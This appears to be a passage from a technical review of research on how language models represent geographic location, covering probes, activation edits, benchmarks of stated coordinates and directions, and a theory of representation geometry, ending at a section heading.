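De Sabbata and colleagues ran 6,294 British place names, 9,959 Italian ones and 4,090 from New York, New Jersey, Connecticut and Pennsylvania through a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. Across three layers, 1,841 neurons (15%) had a statistically significant Moran's I of at least 0.3.

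This is less impressive than it sounds, because every prompt named a region. British places came with their nation (England, Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland), Italian places with their province, and American places with their state. The researchers then averaged the activations over the whole prompt, including the region's name. A neuron that responded only to the word "Wales" would have a high Moran's I, since most Welsh places have Welsh neighbours.

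The more interesting neurons follow patterns that the prompts didn't name. One in an early layer had high values for New York State and Northern Ireland, which were in the prompts, but its values also rose steadily from northern to southern Italy. The Italian prompts didn't mention north or south, so the model's activations for the provinces must already reflect something about how they are arranged. This is good evidence that the model encodes the arrangement of regions within a country, although income, dialect and climate also change from north to south in Italy.

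Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so De Sabbata and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer. This network rewrites each activation as a combination of features, each intended to have one meaning. Of its 32,768 features, 99.53% were 0 for every place name, leaving about 150 in use. Sixty-seven of these, more than two-fifths, met the same threshold for Moran's I, showing a clear spatial pattern.

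The examples they describe differ in kind:

| Feature | Where its values are high | Was the area named in the prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| One region | Wales | Yes |
| A broader region | Southern Italy | No |
| Two distant areas | North-east Italy, especially around Venice, and north-west England, especially around Liverpool | No |
| Large cities | New York, Philadelphia, Pittsburgh, London, Manchester and Milan | No |

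The southern Italy feature seems to mark a region between a province and a country in scale, which supports Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture that models represent places at several nested scales. The Venice and Liverpool feature is harder to interpret. De Sabbata and colleagues point out that Genoa was an important port like those two cities, yet the feature is not high there. The large-city feature indicates the kind of place a name refers to rather than its location.

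The most local pattern they report is in the final layer, where one neuron's values form a patchwork across Italy. Every Italian prompt names the province, so the patchwork could reflect only the province names. Subtracting each province's average before calculating Moran's I would remove that explanation. If neighbouring places still had similar values, that would be evidence that the neuron encodes position within provinces.

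## Editing internal states: does the model use the region or the position?

A successful probe shows that researchers can compute location from a model's activations, but not that the model uses this information when it writes an answer. Later layers might ignore it or rely on something else that correlates with location.

*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) found that the same steering vectors contained both information the model used and information it did not. Researchers extract steering vectors from a model's activations and add them back in to change its behaviour. These vectors encoded how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another, and editing that quantity changed which structures the model preferred. They also encoded an error signal that could have helped the model learn from examples in its prompt, but the model did not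 use it when producing text.

In 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar objection to the Llama-2 world map, writing that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". The map puts a fair number of North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus quotes, proposed asking the model how far one of these cities is from a city that the map places correctly. If the model uses the map, the error in its answer should match the error in the map. Davis was willing to bet at very long odds that the errors would not match.

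If the model's answer for the distance matched the probe's misplacement of the city, that would be strong evidence that the model uses the map. A correct distance would be little evidence either way, because the misplacement may come from the probe. Ridge regression pulls uncertain predictions towards the mean of the probe's training data, which lies across the Atlantic from American cities. The model's later layers do not apply the probe's weights, so they need not repeat its mistakes. The model may also have learned the distance directly from its training text.

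Gurnee and Tegmark accepted that decoding information from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. To test this directly, researchers edit an activation, let the remaining layers run, and see how the output changes. But even a successful edit may not show whether the model uses a region or a position. If researchers measure a category, such as the name of a country, all three readings can explain the result. Measuring a coordinate or a distance is more informative, as long as the edit leaves the country unchanged.

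### Switching off single neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons in Llama-2 whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They then set one such "space neuron" at a time to 0 in the 7B model, ran the model on Wikipedia articles, and recorded where its next-word prediction loss increased most. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next word.

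For one space neuron in layer 20, seven of the ten largest increases in loss were on codes from the Köppen climate classification, all either "Aw" (tropical savanna) or "Am" (tropical monsoon). The other three were on a month and two temperatures. The largest increase was 2.1, so the probability of the correct code fell to about an eighth of its original value.

For a second neuron in the same layer, five of the ten largest increases were on the word "Europe", in sentences about places such as Mount Etna, Tenerife and Mount Elbrus. Two more were on "Western" and "Southern", where "Europe" was the likely next word.

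These results show that the neurons affect the model's predictions, but nearly all the affected predictions are categories. A neuron that marks places as tropical would produce the first list, and one that marks them as European would produce the second, even if the model had no information about where in the tropics or Europe they are. The lists also contain only the worst cases from a large amount of text, and the paper does not compare these neurons with neurons unrelated to location.

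The same paper includes a better test, but of time rather than place. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model sentences saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19", then set a "time neuron" to a range of values. The predicted decade changed for all three works. They don't report setting a space neuron to a range of values and asking for a latitude.

### Pushing a city towards other coordinates

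Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited whole activations instead of single neurons. They used two fairly small models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion), and cities from 100 countries. They first trained probes to predict each city's coordinates, then used the probes to work out how to change an activation so that the predicted location moved. For a linear longitude probe with weights w, the squared error for an activation a and a target longitude y is (w·a − y)². Its gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, is:

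2(w·a − y)w

Every step against the gradient therefore moves the activation along w, until the probe predicts the target.

In Chen and colleagues' first test, a separate classifier predicted each city's country from the model's last layer. Moving activations in an earlier layer towards the cities' true coordinates made the classifier more accurate, and moving them away made it less accurate. Random changes had no effect. In one example, they moved GPT-Neo's activation for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores fell for Japan, China and South Korea and rose for Argentina and Brazil, but not by enough to change its prediction.

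This looks like a city moving across a map, but unordered labels would give the same result. Suppose that a model has only the orthogonal country markers described at the start of this report, for 100 countries. The probe adds them up, each multiplied by its country's longitude ℓ, so moving the prediction by Δ degrees changes the strength of each country's marker by:

Δ × ℓ / Σℓ²

If the longitudes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 70 degrees, Σℓ² is 490,000. Moving Tokyo from Japan's longitude to Argentina's makes Δ equal to −202.

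| Country | Longitude | Marker before the edit | Marker after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 138 | 1 | 0.94 |
| South Korea | 128 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Brazil | −53 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Argentina | −64 | 0 | 0.03 |
| United States | −98 | 0 | 0.04 |

The probe now puts Tokyo at Argentina's longitude. Asian countries have lost strength and countries in the Americas have gained it, but Japan is still far ahead. Chen and colleagues observed the same pattern, although the model in this example has no spatial arrangement.

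Chen and colleagues' second test examined GPT-Neo's own next-word prediction. The prompt named a city and its administrative district and continued "is located in the country of". They edited the activation at the end of the city's name in layer 12. The share of correct answers rose by only 0.0018, or about one city in 550, after 80 steps towards the true coordinates, but fell by 0.496, to nearly zero, after 80 steps away from them.

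Chen and colleagues take the fall as evidence that the model uses spatial information, and suggest that accuracy barely rose because the model was already close to its best. But if a fall of 0.496 took the accuracy almost to zero, the model must have been wrong about roughly half of the cities before the edit. Giving it the right coordinates fixed almost none of these errors, which is hard to explain if GPT-Neo derives a city's country from the position that the probe decodes.

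The fall is weaker evidence than it looks because steps away from the target can continue indefinitely and take the activation far outside its normal range, while steps towards it stop changing the activation once the probe's error reaches zero. The paper doesn't report how a random edit of the same size affects the next word.

The outcome in both tests is also a country, so even a large improvement would not have shown whether the model uses the region or the position. The same problem occurs in experiments on the positions of objects. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), edits along directions such as "right" succeeded in 74.3% of cases, but an edit counted as a success if the model named the intended direction, regardless of how far the object had moved.

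### Swapping one attribute of a city

If a model stores a city's latitude separately from its country, an edit should be able to change one without changing the other. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for such edits that covers six attributes of cities: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

Each edit involves two cities. The model processes a question about Paris, for example, and the researchers replace part of its activation at "Paris" with the same part from a sentence about Tokyo. If that part encodes only the continent, the model should now answer that Paris is in Asia but that its people still speak French. The benchmark has three scores:

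- **Cause** is how often the answer about the edited attribute changes to the second city's value.
- **Iso** is how often answers about the other attributes stay the same, averaged over those attributes.
- **Disentangle** is the average of Cause and Iso.

Huang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on 800 cities, using questions that the model nearly always answered correctly (within two degrees, for coordinates). Their best method trains on many examples to learn which part of the activation to swap, and is rewarded both for changing the intended answer and for keeping the other answers the same. The table gives its scores, in percent, on cities it did not train on.

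| Attribute edited | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 69.2 | 92.1 | 80.7 |
| Time zone | 62.4 | 92.9 | 77.7 |
| Country | 65.6 | 82.7 | 74.2 |
| Longitude | 46.0 | 93.1 | 69.6 |
| Latitude | 47.6 | 91.4 | 69.5 |
| Language | 51.7 | 86.4 | 69.1 |

The latitude and longitude scores matter most here because the answers are numbers. In nearly half of the swaps, the model gave the second city's latitude, while more than 90% of its other answers stayed the same. If the model could work out latitude only from a country marker, changing the latitude would require changing that marker, which would also change its answer about the country. So Llama-2's answers about coordinates seem to depend on something besides the marker it uses to name the country.

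The edit may not be changing a position, because Llama-2 could have memorised Marseille's latitude as a number, much like its dialling code, without placing the city relative to any other. The high Iso scores are slight evidence for this. If a model worked out a city's latitude, continent and time zone from a single internal position, moving the city from 36° N to 35° S should change the other answers too. But the method's training rewards it for leaving those answers unchanged, so it may have found a part of the activation that affects only the stated latitude.

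Most pairs of cities in a worldwide set are in different countries, so the scores mainly reflect large differences in latitude. Huang and colleagues do not report separate results for pairs in the same country.

Editing latitude tended to change longitude, and vice versa, with every supervised method the researchers used. This might mean that the model stores location as a unit, either as a position or as a region. It could also happen because both answers are numbers in the same format.

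An earlier version of the method had no reward for leaving other answers alone, and with it, an edit to nearly any attribute of a city also tended to change its continent. That version changed the latitude more often than the later one (63.2% of the time) but left only 52.7% of the other answers intact. We should expect edits to affect the continent if the model uses a map, because a city that moves far enough ends up on another continent. We should also expect this if the model uses labels and those for country, language and time zone each carry information about the continent, as time zone names often do explicitly (e.g. "Asia/Shanghai").

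*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark of interpretability methods, repeated the city test on newer models, but only for country, continent and language. Its score combines the two goals, with half of the questions about the edited attribute and half about the others. The table shows results for the most successful method at its best layer, next to those for a crude edit that replaces the city's entire activation.

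| Attribute edited | Gemma-2 2B, best method | Gemma-2 2B, whole activation | Llama-3.1 8B, best method | Llama-3.1 8B, whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 85% | 62% | 83% | 62% |
| Language | 70% | 56% | 70% | 57% |
| Country | 67% | 57% | 64% | 53% |

Replacing everything should score about 50%, because it changes both the answers that should change and those that should not. The best method improves on this crude edit by more than 20 points for continent, but by only about 10 for country. This fits a hierarchy of labels, in which a city's country largely determines its continent and language, so it is hard to change the country alone. These results support the view that models use region labels at more than one level, but they do not test whether models use position.

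### Centres in activation space

In RAVEL, Huang and colleagues edited the activation at a city's name. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, instead studied the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Rana gave 2,256 questions to four open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The questions share 62 answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports.

Activations for questions that a model answered in the same way clustered around a common centre, which Rana calculated as their average. The grouping appeared abruptly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of activations closest to the centre for the answer the model went on to give rose from 32% in layer 14 to 71% in layer 15.

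Rana then took questions that a model had answered wrongly and moved their activations from the centre of the wrong answer to the centre of the right one:

new activation = old activation + (centre of right answer − centre of wrong answer)

Late in the network, these moves made the models give the right answer 83% to 97% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% for random moves of the same size. Before the layer where the grouping appeared, they worked at most 1% of the time. Rana notes that the late moves might simply write the answer into the activation. The better evidence that the models use these centres is that the moves start to work only after the grouping appears.

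Rana calls these averages "answer centroids", but elsewhere in this report "centroid" means a point on a map, given by latitude and longitude. Rana's centroid for France is a list of thousands of activation values, averaged over questions with the answer "France", whether they ask about a French film or a French town. Answers with no location, such as sports, have centroids too.

The clustering is therefore no evidence that a model encodes only the country. Questions that ask for a town's country should end in similar activations for all French towns, even if the model encodes exactly where each one is, because the correct answer is the same. The centres also don't show that countries are arranged spatially, since the edits would work equally well if France's centre were no closer to Italy's than to Japan's. To test that, researchers could compare the distances between centres with distances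 on the globe. Chen and colleagues did something similar with GPT-Neo's average activations for cities in each country and found a rank correlation of only about 0.2, though this doesn't measure whether the model uses the arrangement.

### Edits that change a stated number

Heinzerling and Inui (*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, 2024) edited models' internal representations of latitude and longitude and measured the numbers the models stated. They asked questions such as "What is the longitude of Pine Bluff?" and also asked about years of birth and death, populations and elevations. For each property, they used 1,000 well-known people or places to find the directions in the activations that best predicted the model's own answers. They then moved the activations for 100 other people or places along these directions in 80 steps and recorded the answer at each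 step.

The clearest example in the paper is the philosopher Karl Popper's year of birth. As the edit grew stronger, Llama-2-13B's answer moved from the correct 1902 to years such as 1929, 1957 and 1968. Across all the people tested, the rank correlation between the strength of the edit and the year the model gave was 0.84. The correlation for longitude was 0.55, lower than for population (0.65) or elevation (0.88).

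Longitude answers respond to graded edits, but weakly. This may be partly because longitude wraps around in the Pacific, and because each edit used a single direction although several were needed to predict the answers well.

Even a stronger correlation would not have shown whether the model uses the region or the position, because the edits did not hold the country fixed. Moving along a longitude direction can strengthen the markers of eastern countries and weaken those of western ones, as in the Tokyo example. If the model then output a typical longitude for the country with the strongest marker, its answers would move steadily east. The published examples contain jumps and plateaus. The model's answer for the population of Zittau, a town in Germany, went from 40,000 to 1.3 billion, roughly the population of China, and then to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the world. Heinzerling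 and Inui suggest that such plateaus may reflect numbers common in the training text.

The edits also affected properties they were not meant to change. In Llama-2-13B, the average rank correlation between an edit and the answers about other properties was 0.58, about as high as the correlation between longitude edits and the answers about longitude. Some of these side effects are reasonable, since a person born later usually dies later. But Heinzerling and Inui also consider that some directions may encode something like "a larger number" regardless of the property. If the longitude direction is partly of this kind, an edit could change the stated longitude without changing where the model represents the place to be.

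### Moving a town without changing its country

An experiment to test whether the model uses the region or the position would have to shift a place's encoded position within its country, keep the encoded country fixed, and measure an output that can vary by degree. None of the edits described above does all three.

France would be a suitable place to try it. Researchers would first train a latitude probe on French towns only. Its direction w might still overlap with a marker for Italy, for example because towns in the south-east have Italian-sounding names. They would therefore remove from w whatever it shares with the directions that separate France from other countries. To move a town Δ degrees north, they would then change its activation to:

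a + Δ × w / (w·w)

Finally, they would ask the model several questions about the town. The table shows what should happen if the model uses position and the edit moves Lyon two degrees north. All distances are straight-line.

| Question about Lyon | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude | 45.8° N | 47.8° N |
| Distance from Marseille | about 280 km | about 500 km |
| Distance from Paris | about 390 km | about 220 km |
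| Country | France | France |

The two distances are the most useful outcomes because they should change in opposite directions. An edit that only made the model state larger numbers would increase both. A memorised latitude would change neither, unless the model calculated distances from it.

If the model uses only the country, none of these answers should change systematically while the country remains France. If it uses labels for regions such as Burgundy, small edits should have little effect, and a larger edit should make the answers jump when it changes the label. The answers should change in proportion to edits of half a degree, one degree and two degrees only if the model uses position. Zhou and colleagues have shown that edits towards chosen values of a graded quantity can work in language models, although they edited verb bias rather than latitude.

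A simpler version would use the RAVEL method on pairs of cities in the same country. Swapping the latitude part of Marseille's activation into Lyon's can't change the country, since both cities are in France. The swap also uses values that the model produces naturally, which avoids pushing activations outside their normal range. The questions about distance would still be needed to distinguish a position from a memorised number.

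A negative result would be harder to interpret than a positive one. The model can recover the original location by attending to the town's name from later words, and an edit in the wrong layer may do nothing, as most of Rana's early edits did. Heinzerling and Inui got the best results by editing five neighbouring layers and up to four word fragments at once. If an edit failed within France, researchers would therefore need to show that the same procedure can make the model place a city in a different country before concluding that the model does not use position within France.

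## Coordinates and directions that models state in answers

Researchers can also learn from the answers of unedited models. A model that infers a city's location from its state or country should make a recognisable kind of mistake, which psychologists first found in people.

### Why people misplace Reno

In a 1970s experiment, people in San Diego drew a line on a circle to show the direction from their city to Reno, Nevada. Most drew it pointing northeast, but Reno is northwest of San Diego because the coast of California slants so far east as it runs south.

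Stevens and Coupe (1978), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations*, explained such errors with a model of memory in which people store the spatial relation between two places only if both are in the same larger unit, such as a state. For other pairs, people infer the relation by combining those within and between units. Nevada lies mostly east of California, so people infer that Reno is east of San Diego.

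*Distortions in Cognitive Maps* (Tversky, 1992) reports that people made the same kind of error with invented maps they had learned for an experiment, so the error doesn't depend on what they had read about real places. It also describes an experiment on towns in North Dakota and Minnesota. People took longer to judge which of two towns in the same state was further east or west the closer together the towns were, but they answered quickly at any distance when the towns were in different states.

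These people clearly had some information about position within a state, but they seem not to have needed it when the states alone suggested an answer. A language model that puts Reno northeast of San Diego may therefore still encode where both cities are within their states.

### Fourteen questions about directions

Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, put similar questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 70B, all of which newer models have long since replaced. They asked whether one city was northeast, southeast, southwest or northwest of another, and told the models to reply with only the direction. They asked each of the 14 questions ten times, starting afresh each time.

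Fulman and colleagues expected the surrounding regions to suggest the wrong answer to seven questions. GPT-4 answered these correctly 32.9% of the time, GPT-3.5 15.7% and Llama-2 7.1%. On the other seven, all three models scored above 85%.

The table lists the seven misleading questions. The third column is a rough calculation from the centres of the American states, Baja California, Ontario, Italy and Monaco. The angle is the gap between the true direction and the nearest of due north, south, east and west. The last three columns give the number of correct answers out of ten.

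| Question | Correct answer | Direction between region centres | Angle | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmington, Delaware, to Philadelphia | Northeast | Northwest | 35° | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| San Diego to Reno | Northwest | Northeast | 17° | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Memphis to Milwaukee | Northeast | Northwest | 12° | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tijuana to San Antonio | Southeast | Northeast | 11° | 1 | 3 | 0 |
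| Portland, Oregon, to Toronto | Southeast | Northeast | 4° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monaco to Chicago | Southwest | Southwest | 2° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome to Philadelphia | Southwest | Southwest | 2° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first five questions, the most common wrong answer was the direction between the regions' centres, as the explanation for Reno predicts. Two failures on the supposedly easy questions also fit this explanation. GPT-4 never put Quito southwest of New York and usually answered southeast, while GPT-3.5 never put Philadelphia northeast of Havana and usually answered northwest. The centre of the United States is far enough west that comparing the regions' centres would give both wrong answers.

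Relying on the centres of countries and states doesn't explain the wrong answers about Monaco and Rome. Italy's centre is further north than Pennsylvania's, so a model that used only those centres would have answered correctly. The scoring treats the Earth as a flat map, which may partly explain these errors. The shortest route from Rome to Philadelphia starts towards the northwest, as does the one from Monaco to Chicago, and the route from Portland to Toronto starts slightly north of east. No model ever got these three questions right, but the usual answer to each matches the direction in which the shortest route starts. Without these three, GPT-4 scores 58%, GPT-3.5 28% and Llama-2 13%, still well below their scores on the easier questions.

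The sample is very small. Sixteen of the 21 scores in the table are either 0 or 10, so repeating a question mostly showed that the models answered it consistently, and the experiment in effect compares seven questions with seven others.

Another possible explanation is the angles, which average 12 degrees for the misleading questions and 19 for the rest. A small angle makes the choice harder. A model with a slightly inaccurate position for Toronto could easily place it east of Portland correctly but get northeast or southeast wrong. Fulman and colleagues found that most wrong answers got the nearest of the four main directions right, except for Wilmington. But the angle can't explain everything, because all three models were always right about Lisbon to New York, where it is only 2 degrees. They may, however, simply answer "northwest" for any trip from southern Europe to the United States.

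GPT-4 also gave the correct coordinates for Portland and Toronto but got the direction between them wrong, so whatever produced the coordinates did not determine its answer about direction.

Questions about two cities in the same state are a better test of whether models know where places are within a region, because models can't infer the answer from the state. There were only two such questions, both about Texas. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got them right every time, and Llama-2 was right 14 times out of 20. A follow-up, *Evidence for Systematic Bias in the Spatial Memory of Large Language Models* (Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf, 2024), asked GPT-4 which of two Californian cities is further west. GPT-4 always wrongly chose San Diego over Fresno, and was right only half the time about Los Angeles and San Francisco.

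GPT-4 also always said that Philadelphia was closer to Pittsburgh, about 450 kilometres away but in the same state, than to New Haven, about 250 kilometres away. People similarly judge landmarks that they group together to be closer to each other than they are. Fulman and colleagues say that the follow-up is not a statistically valid test, but the errors are what we would expect if state membership influenced the answers.

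### Retesting with the coordinates supplied

In 2026, *GPSBench* tested GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released in April 2025, on the 22 questions from the follow-up. GPT-4.1 scored 70% on the ten questions about regions and directions, no better than GPT-4's 75% in 2024, and 50% on four questions about Europe and North America. When the prompt included both cities' coordinates, it scored 100% on both sets.

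So GPT-4.1 could compare two latitudes well when given them. A model that writes out its reasoning could recall the latitudes and compare them without using the region. The question would then test its recall and arithmetic more than any internal arrangement of cities.

Other parts of the retest are harder to trust. GPT-4.1 scored 0% on the eight questions about which city is closer or further west, with or without coordinates. The older GPT-4 had always answered some of these correctly, so this looks more like a problem with the format or scoring than a limit on spatial reasoning. The paper's example question also asks whether Toronto is northeast or northwest of Portland, although on a flat map it is neither.

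### Countries, provinces and cities

*GPSBench* is much larger than this retest, with 57,800 questions in 17 tasks, built from the coordinates of 18,196 places. Nine tasks need only calculation, such as finding the distance between two points. The other eight also need knowledge of real places. The researchers tested 14 models available in January 2026 from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Mistral. The models had no tools and used little or no extended reasoning.

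In one task, models are given only the names of two cities on the same continent, 200 to 3,000 kilometres apart, and choose the direction between them from four options. Guessing would score 25%. The models averaged 51.8%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 87.2%. This test is far larger than Fulman's, but the paper doesn't separate pairs in the same country from pairs in different ones, or compare the scores with those of a country-mean predictor.

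The answer key may also lower scores. GPT-5.1 calculated bearings with 99.9% accuracy, but scored only 70.7% when given the coordinates and asked to choose north, south, east or west. In one published example, the key gives "west" for a route whose initial bearing is about 321 degrees, which is closer to north.

No model named the right city from its coordinates more than 23% of the time. Accuracy for the country ranged from 59% to 97%, and when the models got the city wrong, they named the right country 80.4% of the time.

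The scoring counts a neighbouring city as completely wrong, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that models encode regions and little else. For coordinates in Emure-Ekiti, a Nigerian town, GPT-4.1 answered Akure, a larger city about 35 kilometres away and the capital of the neighbouring state. The answer was wrong about the region but nearly right about the position. A model that located every point to within 40 kilometres would often fail in this way. The distance between the named city and the true one would be a better measure, and researchers could compare it with the distance to the country's or province's centroid.

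The researchers also tested whether the models had memorised coordinates. Shifting the coordinates by up to about a kilometre hardly affected accuracy, which they took as a sign of general geographic knowledge. But a kilometre is only about 0.01 degrees of latitude, so the first digits usually stay the same, and a model could still match them to coordinates it had memorised.

In a more demanding test, the models received a city's name and one of its coordinates and had to give the other. On average, they came within 0.1 degrees only 8.3% of the time, and the best model did so 12.4% of the time. They had not memorised the whole database, which includes towns as small as 15,000 people, but they could still have memorised the coordinates of famous places.

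### Locating colonial land grants

For most of these tests, nobody has calculated how well a model could do with region labels alone. Mioduski (2025) included such a baseline in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants*. The task was to estimate the coordinates of 43 pieces of land from short summaries of grants recorded between 1695 and 1732.

With one request per grant, OpenAI's o3 model had a mean error of 23.4 kilometres and a median of 14.3. A script that looked for a county name in the summary and guessed the centre of that county had a mean error of 80.3 kilometres.

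This gap overstates how well o3 could locate grants within counties. The script used the centres of present-day counties, and many colonial counties were much larger than the modern counties with the same names. For seven grants it found no county and used the centre of Virginia. A modern Virginia county averages about 1,100 square kilometres. In a square county of that size, evenly spread places would be about 13 kilometres from the centre on average. A model that always gave the centre of the correct modern county would therefore have a smaller mean error than o3.

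The model has to interpret a description of the land as well as know roughly where the landmarks are, so the task measures more than stored positions. One summary places a grant in Charles City County, on the south side of the James River, beginning at the Black Water and running to the Nottoway Path. For summaries that mentioned only neighbours and minor paths, the median error rose above 70 kilometres.

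Two checks suggest that knowledge of landmarks mattered most. Letting o3 reason for about six times as long reduced its mean error by only a kilometre. Combining five answers per grant gave a mean error of 19.2 kilometres, which rose only to 20.6 kilometres when Mioduski hid the landowners' names, so the model was not simply recalling who owned which land. But the model may have seen the modern maps that Mioduski used to check the answers.

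### One landmark, a hundred times

*The World As Large Language Models See It* (Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues, 2025) tested how consistent stated coordinates are by asking GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 times each for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck, Austria.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Average offset to the north | 214 m | 316 m |
| Average offset to the east | 39 m | 2–3 m |
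| Standard deviation, north–south | 153 m | 18.5 m |
| Standard deviation, east–west | 32 m | 15 m |
| Root-mean-square error | 268 m | 317 m |

Gemini's answers varied by only tens of metres but were about 300 metres too far north, so consistent answers can still be inaccurate. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that better-known landmarks to the north, such as the Golden Roof, biased the answers in that direction.

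Errors of a few hundred metres are far smaller than those of any probe described so far, but they don't show that either model knows where things are within Innsbruck. The column is close to the old town, so a model that gave the same coordinates for every monument in central Innsbruck could do about as well. Testing several landmarks across the city would show whether the models' coordinates vary with the landmarks' locations.

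Gemini's average longitude was almost exactly right, while its average latitude was off by 316 metres. It may have memorised the longitude better than the latitude. However, the Golden Roof lies almost due north of the column, so a bias towards nearby landmarks could also produce this error.

Abbasi and colleagues also gave the models a grid of 840 points across Austria, 10 kilometres apart, and asked which federal state each was in. GPT-4o was right for 81% of the points and Gemini for 86%. These scores require some association between each state and a range of coordinates, which unordered labels would not provide. But GPT-4o named the correct state for only 47% of the points in the state of Salzburg, so its map of the states was badly distorted in places.

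### Recalled coordinates and decoded ones

A model's stated coordinates and a probe's predictions can be accurate for different reasons. Many websites print coordinates, and a model may simply memorise the digits, as Llama-2 may have done for Marseille's latitude. Such a model could answer more accurately than any probe, even if its activations for nearby landmarks were no more alike than those for distant ones. Accurate coordinates for famous places are therefore weak evidence that a model arranges places spatially.

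Inaccurate coordinates are also weak evidence that a model lacks location information. A probe usually reads one activation partway through the network, whereas the model produces an answer digit by digit after the final layer and can introduce errors along the way. In the experiment on French towns, probes did better when the prompt asked for coordinates, so a model may assemble some of the location information only when it needs it. If the answers cluster around a region's centre, the model could still have a noisy representation of position, as explained earlier.

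Psychologists face a similar problem. Tversky points out that it is hard to tell from people's behaviour whether their memory of a map is distorted or they reason about an accurate memory in a biased way. Researchers can compare an open language model's answers with its activations.

Llama-2-70B would be a natural model to start with, because it never put Reno northwest of San Diego, and Gurnee and Tegmark have already probed a model of that size for the locations of American places. Their probe might make the same mistake, since Reno is only 2.7 degrees west of San Diego and the probe's typical error in longitude would be about 4.8 degrees. This estimate assumes, as earlier, that American places have a standard deviation of 13 degrees of longitude, and that the probe's R² of 0.864 applies to longitude.

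A useful test would therefore need a few hundred pairs of well-known cities whose states suggest the wrong direction. If the probe ordered most pairs correctly while the model's answers matched the direction suggested by the states, the model would be encoding positions that it doesn't use to answer these questions. If the probe's errors also matched that direction, state labels could explain both the probe's results and the model's answers.

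## What geometry the statistics of text should produce

Language models learn from text, so how people write about places should influence how a model represents them. Researchers have worked out what geometry to expect if text mentions nearby places together more often than distant ones. Their theories predict how far apart the representations of two places should be, which is where the three readings differ.

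### Three predictions about distance

Lyon is about 235 kilometres from Turin, 280 from Marseille and 9,800 from Osaka. The table shows how far apart the location-related parts of a language model's activations for these cities should be under each interpretation.

| Pair | Unordered labels | Arranged regions | Position within regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon and Marseille | Identical | Identical | Close |
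| Lyon and Turin | Far apart | Fairly close | Close |
| Lyon and Osaka | As far apart as Lyon and Turin | Far apart | Far apart |

A model could encode both country and position, in which case its representation of Lyon might still be closer to Marseille's than to Turin's. The clearest sign of position is smooth variation within a country. Lyon's representation should be closer to Grenoble's than to Marseille's, and closer to Marseille's than to Brest's.

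### From word counts to distances

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive a smooth geometry from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Write Pᵢ for the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ for how often words i and j appear within 16 words of each other. If the two words were unrelated, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The theory measures the excess:

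Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Mᵢⱼ is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that appear together three times as often as expected by chance. Earlier work had shown that methods such as Word2Vec learn word vectors whose dot products approximate these values (wᵢ·wⱼ ≈ Mᵢⱼ).

The key assumption is that, once word frequency is accounted for, how often two places appear together depends only on the distance d between them. Mᵢⱼ is then some function C(d), and the distance between two word vectors follows from it:

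‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² = 2C(0) − 2C(d)

If C falls as d grows, nearby places have similar vectors, and the vectors change smoothly across the map. Karkada and colleagues mostly use an exponential curve, C(d) = exp(−d/σ), where σ sets how quickly the association fades. If σ is 2,000 kilometres, Lyon's vector would be 0.47 from Turin's, 0.51 from Marseille's, 1.38 from New York's and 1.41 from Osaka's.

The last two are nearly equal, although Osaka is 60% further from Lyon than New York is. The exponential curve flattens out, so all distant places end up about equally far apart, as they would with unordered labels. This suggests another explanation for why probes fail on continents left out of training. Most American places would share so little with places elsewhere that a probe trained without the Americas would predict roughly the mean position of its training places, even if the vectors encoded positions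 within every continent precisely.

### Why a linear probe can read the coordinates

The main theorem describes the principal components of the word vectors, which are the directions along which they vary most. For places evenly spaced around a ring, each component is a sine or cosine wave. With an exponential curve and positions rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the size of each wave is:

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)), where kₙ = πn

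Here n is the number of times the wave repeats around the ring. The size falls as n grows, so the first components are the slowest waves, which separate one side of the ring from the other. Faster waves add finer detail. The result is similar for places on a line.

A probe can recover position because a straight line is a weighted sum of waves:

x = (2/π) × (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

For evenly spread places, the first wave alone gives an R² of 0.61 and the first ten give 0.94. Karkada and colleagues prove more generally that, with r principal components, the best linear probe's squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/r in one dimension and 1/√r on a map. Halving the squared error on a map might therefore take four times as many components. The theorem covers only the places used to fit the probe, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on new ones.

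### The evidence from American states

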